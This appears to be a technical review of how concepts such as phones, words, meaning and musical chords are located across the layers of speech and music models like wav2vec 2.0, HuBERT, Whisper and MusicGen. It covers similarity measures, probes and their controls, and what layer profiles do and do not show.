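# Layer-wise localization of concepts in speech and music models

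## How speech and music models process sound, and what it means to locate a concept in a layer

Neural networks for speech and music turn a recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), then recompute that sequence at each layer. Layer-wise localization is the study of which layers hold information about a concept, such as a vowel, a word or a chord, and which layers the network uses for that concept when it produces its output.

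Knowing which layer holds a concept is useful in practice. Many engineers use these networks as feature extractors by freezing the network, taking the vectors from one layer and training a small model on them. *What Makes a Good Layer?* (Kanatas, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of that layer in music models as still largely heuristic. Other researchers want to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal vectors, and they need to know where to intervene.

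### One second of speech, from samples to layers

Speech recordings for these models usually have 16,000 samples per second, each a number representing the air pressure at that instant. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a speech encoder, a network that produces vectors for later use rather than text or sound. Several later models kept its layout, so it is a good example.

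Seven convolutional layers come first. Each slides a short window along its input and computes one vector at each position. The distance between positions is the layer's stride. The strides are 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which multiply to 320, so the layers reduce one second of sound from 16,000 samples to about 50 vectors, called frames. The exact number is 49, because the windows have to fit inside the recording, but it is usually rounded to 50. Each frame covers 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds, and starts 20 milliseconds after the previous one. Up to this point, a frame's content comes essentially from its own 25 milliseconds of sound.

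The transformer layers combine information from across the recording. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 of these layers and represents each frame with 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per frame. In the first half of each layer, called self-attention, each frame receives a weighted mixture of information from all the frames, with weights that depend on what the frames currently contain. In the second half, a small network transforms each frame separately. Some mixing over time also happens just before the first transformer layer, in a convolution that marks the relative positions of frames and spans 128 of them, or about two and a half seconds.

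Every layer has the same 49 frames, so in the smaller model one second of speech becomes a grid of 12 layers by 49 frames, or 588 vectors. Locating a concept means identifying a region of that grid. Frame 25 in layer 12 lines up with the sound half a second into the recording, but its contents may come from any part of the recording. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls such a vector "contextualized" and reserves "localized" for a vector that depends only on a short stretch of the input.

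### The model families and their training tasks

A model's training task affects which layers represent which concepts, so the task matters more here than the model's name.

wav2vec 2.0 learns from speech without transcripts. The training procedure hides about 49 percent of the frames, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, by overwriting them with a placeholder before they reach the transformer. For each hidden frame the model must then pick out the true content, in a compressed and discrete form, from a line-up that also contains 100 distractors from other hidden frames of the same recording. This is contrastive masked prediction.

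*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) replaces the line-up with a classification task. A standard clustering algorithm first sorts the frames of the training data into 100 groups by their acoustic features, and the model learns to predict the group number of each hidden frame. For a second round of training, the labels come from clustering the vectors in the first model's sixth transformer layer into 500 groups. The larger versions use labels from the ninth layer of the second-round model. HuBERT's training therefore already involves choosing a layer. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the cluster labels but mixes noise or a second voice into parts of some recordings, while the labels still describe the original speech. WavLM can do well only if it separates the main speaker from the added sound.

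Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*) trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts. Its input is a mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. A convolution reduces this to one frame every 20 milliseconds. An encoder of 4 to 32 layers, depending on model size, processes the frames, and a decoder of the same depth then produces the transcript one token at a time.

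Music encoders use masked prediction, as speech models do, but with different targets. *MERT* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) trains its model to predict both discrete codes from EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, and the constant-Q transform, a spectrum that makes pitch relations easy to see by giving every octave the same number of frequency bins. MERT runs at 75 frames per second. *A Foundation Model for Music Informatics* (Won, Hung and Le, 2023) introduces MusicFM, an encoder whose labels require no learning. A fixed random matrix shrinks each slice of the spectrogram, and the closest entry in a fixed random table of 8,192 supplies the label. With the rest of the encoder unchanged, random labels raised chord accuracy to 0.636, from 0.574 for a MERT-style model. *MuQ* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains the table on music before using it, because results with a random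 table depend heavily on its random values.

*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) introduces MusicGen, which generates music by predicting EnCodec codes in order, much as a language model predicts words. Each second of music has 50 frames, and each frame has four codes. The first code is a coarse approximation, and the other three successively correct it. MusicGen predicts four codes per step but staggers them, so that the second code lags one frame behind the first, the third two frames, and the fourth three. A vector inside MusicGen therefore takes its input from four neighbouring frames. It can use only earlier steps, because the later ones have not been generated yet. The text prompt enters at every layer through a second attention step over the encoded text.

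Text-to-music diffusion models start from random noise in a compressed version of the whole clip and clean it up over a series of steps, rather than working from left to right. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) warns against confusing two time axes, the playback time of the music and the progress of the denoising, where every step updates the entire excerpt. A concept can therefore be located by denoising step as well as by layer and frame. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) and *Stable Audio 3* (2026) both describe diffusion transformers in which the text prompt again enters every block, and *ACE-Step* (2025) describes an open diffusion model that also handles lyrics. Later interventions read and overwrite the vectors between the blocks, as *A Quantized Native Runtime for On-Device Semantic Audio Generation* (2026) points out for Stable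 Audio 3, whose two versions in that work have 20 and 24 blocks.

Audio-language models take in sound as well as text and answer in text or speech. A common design feeds an audio encoder's vectors into a language model alongside the words of the question. Such a model has two stacks of layers, one in the encoder and one in the language model, so researchers who report a result at "layer 9" need to specify which stack they mean.

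Layer numbers are not directly comparable between models with different numbers of layers. Layer 12 is the last layer of the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model, the middle of the larger one, and a quarter of the way up the two larger MusicGen models, which each have 48 layers. Comparisons across models make more sense in terms of relative depth.

### The concepts to locate

A phone is a single speech sound as someone pronounces it. A phoneme is a class of such sounds that a language treats as one unit for telling words apart. English speakers release a puff of air after the [p] in "pin" but hardly any after the [p] in "spin", so these are two phones. They belong to one phoneme because swapping them never makes a different English word. Replacing the [p] in "pin" with [b] makes "bin", so [p] and [b] belong to different phonemes. A word is a longer unit that has a meaning as well as a sound. Prosody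 is the pitch, timing and loudness of speech, which distinguish "You're leaving." from "You're leaving?"

In music, a pitch class is a note name regardless of octave, so every C on the piano belongs to the same pitch class. Western music has 12 of them. A chord is a set of pitch classes sounding together. It has a root, which is the note that names it, and a quality, such as major or minor. For example, C, E and G make C major, and lowering the E by a semitone makes C minor. The key is the home note and scale that a passage is based on. Tempo is the speed of the beat.

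These concepts span very different lengths of time, so researchers have to choose a time scale before they can measure anything. Won and colleagues used classifiers that predicted a chord every 125 milliseconds, from 24 major and minor chords plus "none", but a key only every two seconds. At 120 beats per minute, one beat lasts half a second, or 25 frames in a model with 50 frames per second. A single frame of raw sound is too short to reveal the tempo, and it hardly ever reveals the key. If a classifier can predict the tempo from a single frame's representation in a deep layer, earlier layers must have added information from other frames.

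To represent a unit longer than one frame, such as a phone or a word, researchers usually combine its frames into one vector, which is called pooling. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) averaged all the frames of each word but only the middle third of each phone, because neighbouring sounds affect a phone's edges.

### Three things that "layer 9 encodes words" can mean

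The weakest reading is that words are decodable at layer 9, meaning that a small classifier trained on that layer's vectors can name the word. Kanatas and colleagues caution that a high score can partly reflect the power of the classifier. A stronger reading is that the model causally uses word information at layer 9. Altering that information should then change the output as predicted, so that a recognizer writes "bin" where it would have written "pin". The third reading is that someone can push the output toward a chosen word by intervening at layer 9, whether or not the model ordinarily represents words there.

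In a central heating system, the thermostat's display shows the room temperature, but covering it with a different number doesn't affect the heating. Cooling the sensor inside the thermostat does turn on the boiler, because the system uses the sensor's reading. A hand valve on the radiator also changes the room's temperature, although nobody could read the current temperature from the valve. Similarly, a classifier that finds words in layer 9 may be detecting information that the model doesn't use, like the number on the display. A vector that makes a music generator play faster may change the tempo without representing the current tempo, like the valve.

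Testing whether a model uses a concept causally also requires an output in which the concept can appear. Radford and colleagues observe that encoders trained without labels lack an equally good decoder, so they need further training before they can transcribe anything. Before fine-tuning, wav2vec 2.0 only outputs a match for a masked frame, and an experimenter can disturb that match without seeing a word change. Causal tests involving words therefore require a model that produces words, such as Whisper, an audio-language model, or an encoder with a recognizer trained on top.

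### Two assumptions from vision and text

Much of the work on sound starts from the idea that concepts appear in one shared order, with simple ones in the lower layers and abstract ones higher up. Findings from image and text models support this idea. In image classifiers, early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures, parts of objects and whole objects. In text models, classifiers tend to recover parts of speech from shallower layers than semantic relations. For speech, Mohamed and colleagues say a good model should learn acoustic, lexical and semantic levels, and Pasad and colleagues proposed a specific order for wav2vec 2.0: acoustic detail, then phones, then word identity, then word meaning. The order is less obvious for music. It is unclear whether a chord is simpler than a beat, and although a key takes longer to establish than a chord, that alone does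 not make it more abstract.

The other assumption is that a concept has a fixed place in the sequence. This is only approximately true in text, because models move information between positions, but "Paris" still takes up one or two positions in a sentence, so a researcher knows where to intervene. A dog in a photograph likewise covers a definite set of patches. In speech, as Hsu and colleagues explain, the units vary in length, their boundaries are unmarked, and the model isn't given a list of them in advance. A word that lasts 400 milliseconds covers about 20 frames, and researchers typically find its edges with a separate program that aligns a transcript with the recording. Attention may have moved some of the word's information outside those edges, which Pasad and colleagues call de-localization. When a measure of word information drops from one layer to the next, the information may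 therefore be gone, or it may be in frames that the measurement left out.

### The methods

Similarity measurement computes how closely a layer's vectors vary with another description of the same sound, such as a spectrogram or a set of word vectors from a text model. Repeating the measurement at every layer gives a layer profile, a curve of similarity against layer depth.

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train on the vectors of a frozen layer to predict a concept. Its accuracy on new recordings is the usual evidence that the concept can be decoded from that layer.

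A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent each of a layer's vectors using a few active features from a large set. Researchers then examine which sounds activate each feature, so they don't have to choose the concepts in advance.

Editing stored vectors means subtracting or erasing a component of vectors already extracted from a model, then measuring what remains. The model does not continue its computation from the edited vectors, so the method provides evidence about how a layer arranges its information but not about how the edit would affect the output.

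Activation patching runs a model on two inputs, such as a recording of "pin" and one of "bin", and copies an internal state from one run into the other. With audio, the two recordings have to line up in time first. If the output switches to match the run the state came from, that state carried information that the model uses.

Steering adds a direction that represents a concept, such as "faster" or "sadder", to a model's internal states at one layer while it runs. If the output changes as intended, the concept can be controlled from that layer, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that direction on its own.

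## Similarity measurements on self-supervised speech models

The best-known layer profiles of self-supervised speech models come from two similarity measures, canonical correlation analysis and mutual information.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how much of the variation in one set of vectors correlates with variation in another. Suppose the first set comes from about 7,000 phone segments cut from recorded speech, with a vector of 768 numbers for each segment, taken from one layer of the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model. The second set comes from the segments' phone labels. With 39 possible phones, each label becomes a vector of 39 numbers, with a 1 in the position of its phone and 0 everywhere else.

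CCA subtracts the average from each set, then finds two weightings. The first, a, reduces each layer vector x to a single number, the weighted sum a·x. The second, b, does the same for each label vector y, which amounts to giving every phone a score. CCA chooses a and b to maximize the correlation between the two numbers across all 7,000 segments, and this maximum is ρ₁. The first pair might, for instance, separate hissing sounds such as [s] from everything else. CCA then finds a second pair with the highest possible correlation ρ₂ whose numbers are uncorrelated with those the first pair produced from the same set. This continues until there are as many pairs as independent directions in the smaller set, here at most 39. An exact formula gives the solution, so finding it doesn't require training a network.

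Plain CCA averages the correlations. The projection-weighted variant, which most of the speech studies use, takes a weighted average, α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …, in which the weights add up to 1. A direction gets a larger weight if it accounts for more of the original vectors, so a match between two noisy directions counts for little. The result lies between 0 and 1. Using ρ₁ alone would not work for phone or word labels, because it is easy to find one direction that matches such labels well. When Pasad (2025) tried it in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, the score for both was high at every layer.

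CCA scores do not depend on scale, so a layer can score well for phones even if phones account for only a small part of the differences between its vectors. With 768 weights to adjust, CCA can also find matches that exist only by chance. In their 2021 study of wav2vec 2.0, Pasad and colleagues in effect fitted and scored the weights on the same segments. In *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) fitted them on eight tenths of the data, tuned on one tenth and scored on the remaining tenth. The profiles kept their shape, which suggests that chance matches had not produced the earlier peaks.

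### Mutual information

Mutual information works on categories, so researchers first sort a layer's vectors into clusters and replace each vector with its cluster number. They then count how often each cluster coincides with each phone. The measure is the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the phone:

I(cluster; phone) = H(phone) − H(phone | cluster)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For K equally frequent labels it equals ln K. The second term can't fall below zero, so ln K is the ceiling, which is 3.66 for 39 phones and 6.21 for 500 words. Pasad and colleagues report ceilings of 3.6 and 6.2 in their data. Their phone counts were only roughly equal, which would lower the first figure slightly.

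With two equally frequent phones, [b] and [p], the maximum score is ln 2, about 0.69. Two clusters reach this maximum if they separate the phones perfectly and score 0 if each holds an even mixture. If each cluster is 90 percent pure, the score is 0.37, barely more than half the maximum, although guessing the phone from the cluster would be right nine times out of ten. A layer that scores half the maximum may therefore separate its phones quite well.

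The number of clusters also affects the height of the curve. Pasad and colleagues used 500 clusters for phones and 5,000 for words, and scored the word clusters on about 6,900 spoken words. Many word clusters must therefore hold only one or two words, and a cluster with a single member predicts its label perfectly whatever the layer contains. This makes the differences between layers more informative than the absolute values.

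### The order of concepts in wav2vec 2.0

Pasad and colleagues first proposed the order from acoustic detail to word meaning in their 2021 study. They compared three versions of wav2vec 2.0 on recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. The 12-layer Base and the 24-layer Large-960 were trained on 960 hours of speech, and the 24-layer Large-60k was trained on 60,000 hours.

To measure acoustic detail, they compared each layer's single-frame representations with the mel spectrogram. Similarity rose over the first few layers, and in the large models it stayed above 0.75 from the fourth convolutional layer to the second transformer layer. These models had therefore learned to compute something close to the hand-designed spectrogram from the raw waveform.

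In Base, mutual information with phone labels was highest around layers 6 and 7, and mutual information with word labels followed a similar curve. To measure meaning, the researchers used CCA to compare each layer with GloVe vectors, which are learned from written text and place words near each other when they occur in similar contexts. This similarity peaked at layers 7 and 8. In Large-60k, phone information had two peaks of about equal height, at layer 11 and at layers 18 to 19. Word information was high throughout layers 12 to 18, and similarity to the GloVe vectors was highest at layers 14 to 16.

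A second kind of test for meaning gave a consistent result. The researchers averaged all occurrences of each word into one vector and checked whether words that people judge to be similar had closer vectors. Layer 15 did best on average across 11 such tests. It did better than a comparison of the words' spellings but worse than GloVe, as one would expect from a model trained without text.

The lower end of the proposed order is well supported, since spectrogram-like detail clearly comes before phones. The evidence for the upper end is weaker than the usual summary suggests. In Base, the phone, word and meaning peaks fall within about two layers. In Large-60k, phone information dips and then rises again above the layers where meaning peaks, so the order holds only up to those layers. Pasad and colleagues suggest that the layers in the dip hold the most contextual information and keep less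 phonetic detail. They attribute the dip to the larger training set rather than the larger network, because Large-960 didn't show one.

### Late layers and the training target

Pasad and colleagues also compared each transformer layer with the output of the convolutional layers, which is the input to the transformer. Similarity fell towards the middle of the network and then rose again. They call this autoencoder-style behaviour, after networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The training task plausibly explains this pattern. For each hidden frame, wav2vec 2.0 has to pick out the true content, which comes from the convolutional features, so the last layers have to produce something that resembles those features.

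The final two layers often broke the trend, but not when the researchers masked parts of the input, as in training, and looked only at the masked frames. In those two layers, masked frames also carried more phone and word information than unmasked ones, while in the other layers they carried less. Most layer profiles come from unmasked recordings, so for the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 they describe frames the network did not have to predict.

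After fine-tuning for speech recognition, the upper layers no longer became more similar to the input. These layers changed most and moved further from the convolutional features, and word information in Large-60k rose in layers 19 to 24. Phone information did not rise as consistently, perhaps because the new task was to transcribe speech into letters.

If the late layers serve the training task, a different task should change their profile. The 2022 comparison covered 11 models, including HuBERT, WavLM, a 53-language relative of wav2vec 2.0 called XLSR-53, and several models that had also learned from images or video of lips. In models of the wav2vec 2.0 type, phone and word information peaked in the middle layers and dropped at the top. In HuBERT and WavLM, it was concentrated nearer the top. Pasad and colleagues also included a network with the same architecture but random weights. Its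 vectors hardly changed from layer to layer, which indicates that the profiles of the trained models result from training.

That comparison could not show which part of training was responsible, because HuBERT differs from wav2vec 2.0 in two ways. It classifies instead of picking the correct answer from a set of candidates, and its correct answers come from a different source. Pasad and colleagues suspected that the source mattered more, because the phone peak was at a lower layer in first-round HuBERT, which was trained on acoustic labels.

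In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) trained two versions of HuBERT for two rounds each, with the same data and labels. One was ordinary HuBERT, and the other used wav2vec 2.0's contrastive task. In both versions, the first round produced a layer-wise profile like wav2vec 2.0's and the second produced one like HuBERT's. Changing the task made no comparable difference. Longer training didn't explain the shift either, since a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as two rounds of HuBERT still followed the first-round pattern.

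The table combines results from Huo and Dunbar with those from Pasad, who added data2vec and the Whisper encoder. In data2vec, a second copy of the network supplies the targets by combining its own top few layers.

| Model | Source of the training target | Phone similarity | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | Its own convolutional features | Falls in the last layers | Falls more steeply |
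| HuBERT, round 1 | Clusters of acoustic features | Falls sharply after layer 9 | Peaks at layers 6–7 (about 0.60), ends near its starting level |
| HuBERT, round 2 | Clusters from layer 6 of round 1 | No sharp fall | Peaks at layer 9 (about 0.66), falls much less |
| HuBERT, round 3 | Clusters from layer 9 of round 2 | Much as in round 2 | Higher peak, higher final value |
| data2vec | Top few layers of a second copy | Two peaks | Two peaks, a couple of layers deeper |
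| Whisper encoder | Transcripts | Peaks at an intermediate layer, then falls slightly | Rises to the last layer |

In each case, the last layers resemble the training target. Clusters of acoustic features don't line up neatly with phones, so a network that has to predict them converts its phone-like middle layers back into acoustic detail. Clusters taken from a trained model's sixth layer are already phone-like, so the next network needs to convert less. Unlike phone information, speaker information in the last layers of Huo and Dunbar's models was highest after the first round of training and dropped with each further round. Their experiment covers only 12-layer models of this family, but in those models, where phone information peaks depends on the training labels as much as on speech.

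### Using the scores to choose a layer

Researchers who build on a frozen speech model often feed a weighted sum of all its layers into a small new network and learn the weights during training. In the 2022 comparison, Pasad and colleagues tested how well those weights indicate which layers matter, compared with their similarity scores. They trained small networks on individual layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT for phone recognition, speech recognition and three tasks that involve understanding a spoken command. They then ranked the layers by performance and compared that ranking with others, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical.

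Across ten combinations of task and model, the word similarity score had a mean rank correlation of 0.90 with task performance. The learned weights had a correlation of 0.66, even though they were trained on the task and the similarity score used only word labels. The best single layer usually matched or beat the weighted sum of all layers, and it was never one of the top two layers. A good similarity score doesn't guarantee success, though. Speech recognizers built on layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 model failed to train, despite a respectable phone score of about 0.6.

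The 2021 study had already used the profiles to improve fine-tuning. Because the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 Base hold less linguistic information, Pasad and colleagues reset some of them to random values before fine-tuning the model for speech recognition. This worked better than keeping the trained values when labelled data was scarce. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, resetting the top three layers cut the word error rate on clean recordings from 49.0 to 44.1 percent. With ten hours, resetting only the last layer cut it from 11.3 to 10.9 percent.

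### Words, and where in a word the information is

A word score could reflect differences in sound, grammar or meaning. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, tried to separate these in ten models by comparing each layer with several descriptions of the same word. One set of vectors captures how a written word sounds. Another gives the word's parts of speech as proportions, so that "light" is 52 percent noun and 41 percent adjective. A third does the same for 41 broad categories of meaning, so that "family" is 96 percent in the "group" category. Words that sound different also tend to differ in grammar and meaning, so testing whether word scores merely reflect phonemes calls for experiments that subtract phoneme information from the vectors.

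In all ten models, similarity to pronunciation peaked at lower layers than similarity to grammar and meaning. In the Base models, grammar and meaning peaked in the same layers. The larger models had a sharper peak for meaning than for grammar. In BERT, a text model, different kinds of grammatical information peak at different layers. Pasad and colleagues suggest that speech models can't do the same because they use most of their layers to process the sounds.

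The layer where meaning peaks can also depend on how meaning is measured. With GloVe vectors, meaning in the large wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 60,000 hours peaked at layers 14 to 16. With the 41 categories, it peaked at layer 11, according to Pasad's thesis. GloVe places "family" near "husband" and "mother", while the categories group it with "government" and "platoon". Anyone who says this model represents meaning at a particular layer therefore needs to specify which kind of meaning they are referring to.

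In the same study, the researchers also tested single frames from five evenly spaced positions in a word, and averages over each quarter of it. Information about word identity was concentrated near the middle. The central frame matched the word labels as well as the average of the whole word did, and so did the averages of the second and third quarters. Because one frame is far shorter than a word, the central frame must contain information that attention brought in from the rest of the word.

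Information can be hard to extract from a model's vectors even when their CCA similarity is high. Pasad and colleagues also tested whether two recordings of the same word have more similar vectors than recordings of two different words. When they averaged each word's frames and compared the averages directly, models with nearly equal CCA scores performed very differently, and wav2vec 2.0 did worst. Aligning the two recordings frame by frame before comparing them improved every model tested and narrowed the gap. In wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT Base, using only the second quarter of each word worked better than using the whole word. A small recurrent network trained on the frames almost closed the gap, with average precisions of 0.93 for wav2vec 2.0, 0.94 for HuBERT and 0.95 for WavLM. This showed that wav2vec 2.0 did contain the information, but spread it unevenly over the frames.

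### Newer encoders and other languages

Most of the evidence so far comes from English audiobooks and attention-based models. Several later studies repeat the measurements on other data or models, some using trained classifiers instead of similarity scores.

In wav2vec 2.0, the lower part of the order is largely consistent across languages. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) reports that in models trained on several languages, phones and lexical tones peak in the middle layers and speaker identity peaks in the early ones. Matching the training and test languages gave a small but consistent benefit in layers 5 to 9. De la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024), in *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, found Mandarin tone and English stress strongest in the middle third of wav2vec 2.0.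 HuBERT and WavLM differed from it mainly in their later layers, as the training-target account predicts.

African American English offers a finer test because its speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test". *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) reports how well classifiers detected the missing consonant. In wav2vec 2.0 Base, accuracy peaked at layer 5, rose again at layer 9 and fell after layer 10. An earlier phonetic profile also peaked at layers 5 and 9, but its higher peak was at layer 9.

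In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on 831 hours of Dutch and compared it with an English model and a multilingual one. The three did about equally well on Dutch sounds at the output of the convolutional layers, but the Dutch model moved ahead in the transformer layers. After fine-tuning, the Dutch model made errors on 10.4 percent of words in read Dutch speech, compared with 12.7 percent for the multilingual model and 21.5 percent for the English one.

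The apparent size of the Dutch advantage depended on the measure. For phones, it was clear when the researchers fitted a weighting of the layer's values to the labels, as CCA also does, but much less clear when they compared distances between the raw vectors. De Heer Kloots and colleagues infer that the language-specific detail may occupy a small part of the vector space. Raw distances may miss this detail because they treat all directions alike, whereas a fitted weighting can emphasize the relevant ones.

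Pasad's thesis found a similar disagreement within one model. For phones in data2vec Base, CCA and a linear classifier gave two peaks, while mutual information and two other measures gave a single peak at layer 4, followed by a steady decline. For words in wav2vec 2.0 Base, all the measures largely agreed. Pasad recommends projection-weighted CCA because its scores tracked task performance most reliably across models, but the data2vec result shows that even the number of peaks can depend on the measure.

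The late-layer pattern also appears in a different architecture. In *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models*, Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025) replaced HuBERT's attention with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the sequence and updates it at each frame. After two rounds of training on HuBERT-style labels, phone similarity rose with depth and peaked at or near the final layer, as in the attention-based versions. Similarity started lower in the Mamba models and rose more steeply.

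Some language models now take in sound without a separate speech encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) applies the method of Pasad and colleagues to two of them, Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small. Phone similarity peaked at layer 8 in Gemma-4 12B and layer 7 in Inkling-Small, while word similarity peaked at layer 9 in both models. Both measures then dropped quickly. Phones again peaked before words, even though these networks have a quite different training history, but the gap of one or two layers is again narrow.

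The order above the phone level does not hold in every model. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) examines wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models trained on Dutch. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, acoustic, phonetic and syllable structure peaked one after another, while word and grammar information mostly peaked together at layer 7. In second-round HuBERT, the more abstract structures peaked before phones, syllables and word forms. The labels for that round came from a middle layer of the first model, so the upper layers had to produce phone-like and word-like content where a simple-to-abstract order would put meaning and grammar. The two HuBERT rounds used the same architecture with different labels, and the change in order between them is the clearest evidence against a single order for all speech models.

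The order of learning doesn't simply match depth in the network. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) tracks the layers over the course of training. The low layers developed their acoustic profile within a few thousand updates, whereas the phoneme peak formed only late in the 650,000-update run. A profile from a partly trained model can therefore lack a phoneme peak that would have appeared with more training.

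### Use, loss and movement

A high similarity score is evidence that a concept is decodable, but not that the model uses it. The correlation of 0.90 with task performance doesn't show use either, because those tests trained a new network on the model's representations. wav2vec 2.0 may carry word identity through layer 7 because it uses words to predict masked frames, or because the features it does use happen to differ from word to word, and the similarity curve would be the same in either case.

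Falling scores are harder to interpret. Phone information that seems to disappear in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 may still be there in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or it may have moved to other frames. Because Pasad and colleagues measured only the middle third of each phone, even a move to the phone's edges would look like a loss. This is a practical concern because, in the word experiments, averaging a word's frames made wav2vec 2.0 look much worse than WavLM, and much of that difference disappeared once the comparison accounted for the frames' timing.

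## Classifiers and sparse autoencoders trained on the layers of speech models

A probe is a trained model, so part of its accuracy may come from what it learns in training rather than from information in the layer. Most controls in this field are designed to separate these two sources of accuracy.

### How researchers train a probe

The simplest probe is linear. For a layer with 768 numbers per frame and a list of 38 phonemes, the probe computes 38 weighted sums of the 768 numbers, one per phoneme, and picks the phoneme with the largest sum. Training adjusts the weights and a constant added to each sum, 29,222 values in total, until the correct phoneme tends to have the largest sum. Researchers train a separate probe for each layer and preferably test it on speakers who were not in the training data.

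Many studies report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Averaging it over phones gives rare phones as much weight as common ones. For continuous quantities such as pitch, the probe is a regression and the usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

The early study *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Belinkov and Glass, 2017) probed DeepSpeech2, a speech recognizer with two convolutional layers followed by seven recurrent layers, which pass information from frame to frame. The probe classified single frames into 60 phones. Always guessing the most common phone would give 7.25 percent accuracy. The probe's accuracy rose after the first convolution, dropped sharply after the second, recovered to 33.7 percent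 at the fifth recurrent layer and then fell again. The network therefore kept phone information even though it was trained only to output letters, but it kept less near the top.

Part of that curve's shape came from how it was measured. Each convolution halved the number of frames, so probes on the recurrent layers had about a quarter as many training examples as a probe on the input, and each frame covered more sound. When Belinkov and Glass ran the convolutions without skipping frames, the curve across the recurrent layers was smoother and declined less at the top, but the drop at the second convolution remained.

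### What can mislead a probe

A large enough probe trained on a spectrogram is a phone recognizer, so if researchers put such a probe on every layer, they would learn little about the layers from high scores. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this problem in text models. In a control task, every word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with a hidden layer, and more selective.

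Speech researchers more often shuffle the labels at random and check that accuracy falls to chance. This is a weaker test because no probe, however large, can predict random labels on new recordings. The check can expose a faulty set-up, but it can't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning.

Repeating the measurement with a simpler probe is a more informative check. Belinkov and Glass found that a linear probe scored lower but gave similar trends across layers. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* reports that HuBERT's phoneme peak moved from layer 5 in the first round of training to layer 9 in the second, with both a linear probe and one with a hidden layer. But simple probes may miss information that a layer holds in a more complex form, as *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised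 Speech Representations* (2025) points out.

A network's architecture can also produce a layer profile without any training. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) compared trained networks with randomly initialized copies. The networks were a transformer speech recognizer, a recurrent speech recognizer, and a recurrent network that matches images with spoken captions. In the untrained recurrent networks, a per-frame probe found more phoneme information in each successive layer. In the image-matching network, the untrained scores were close to the trained ones at every layer.

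Chrupała and colleagues attribute this to the way recurrent layers mix each frame with its neighbours. Even with random weights, this mixing adds local context that helps identify phonemes. The untrained transformer had a flat profile because its attention combines frames across the whole recording, starting in the first layer. The pattern in the trained recurrent networks therefore came largely from their architecture, but probing only those networks would have made it look like a result of learning.

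Chrupała and colleagues got a different result when they averaged all the frames of an utterance and trained a probe to predict which phonemes occurred anywhere in it. In the untrained recurrent networks, the averages were near zero and carried little information, while the probe did better on the trained networks from the first recurrent layer onward. Learning therefore had a weak effect on the earlier measurement and a strong effect on this one, for the same networks and phonemes. The researchers recommend using both measurements, always with an untrained baseline.

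A network with random weights is still a lenient baseline, since it has learned nothing about sound. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* adds a stricter one, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on non-speech recordings. One of the paper's probes reconstructs the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. Reconstructions from the models trained on speech came to match the true links better than a dummy structure that joins each word to its neighbours, while those from the model trained on other sounds matched them less well than the dummy structure did. This is good evidence that speech training contributed something beyond word order.

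Correlated labels make probe results harder to interpret. Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe can predict grammar just by recognizing words. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) separates such concepts by reversing the probe, using a regression to predict a layer's vectors from descriptions of the sound, phones, speaker, grammar and words. The study then removes one description and measures how much more of the variation goes unexplained. Grammar and words each explained some variation that the other descriptions did not.

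The reversed probe also puts different concepts on a common scale, which ordinary probes do not. Using single frames from wav2vec 2.0 Base, Shen and colleagues identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the phone with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer. These accuracies depend on the number of categories and how easy they are to tell apart, so they don't show that the model represents speakers more strongly than phones.

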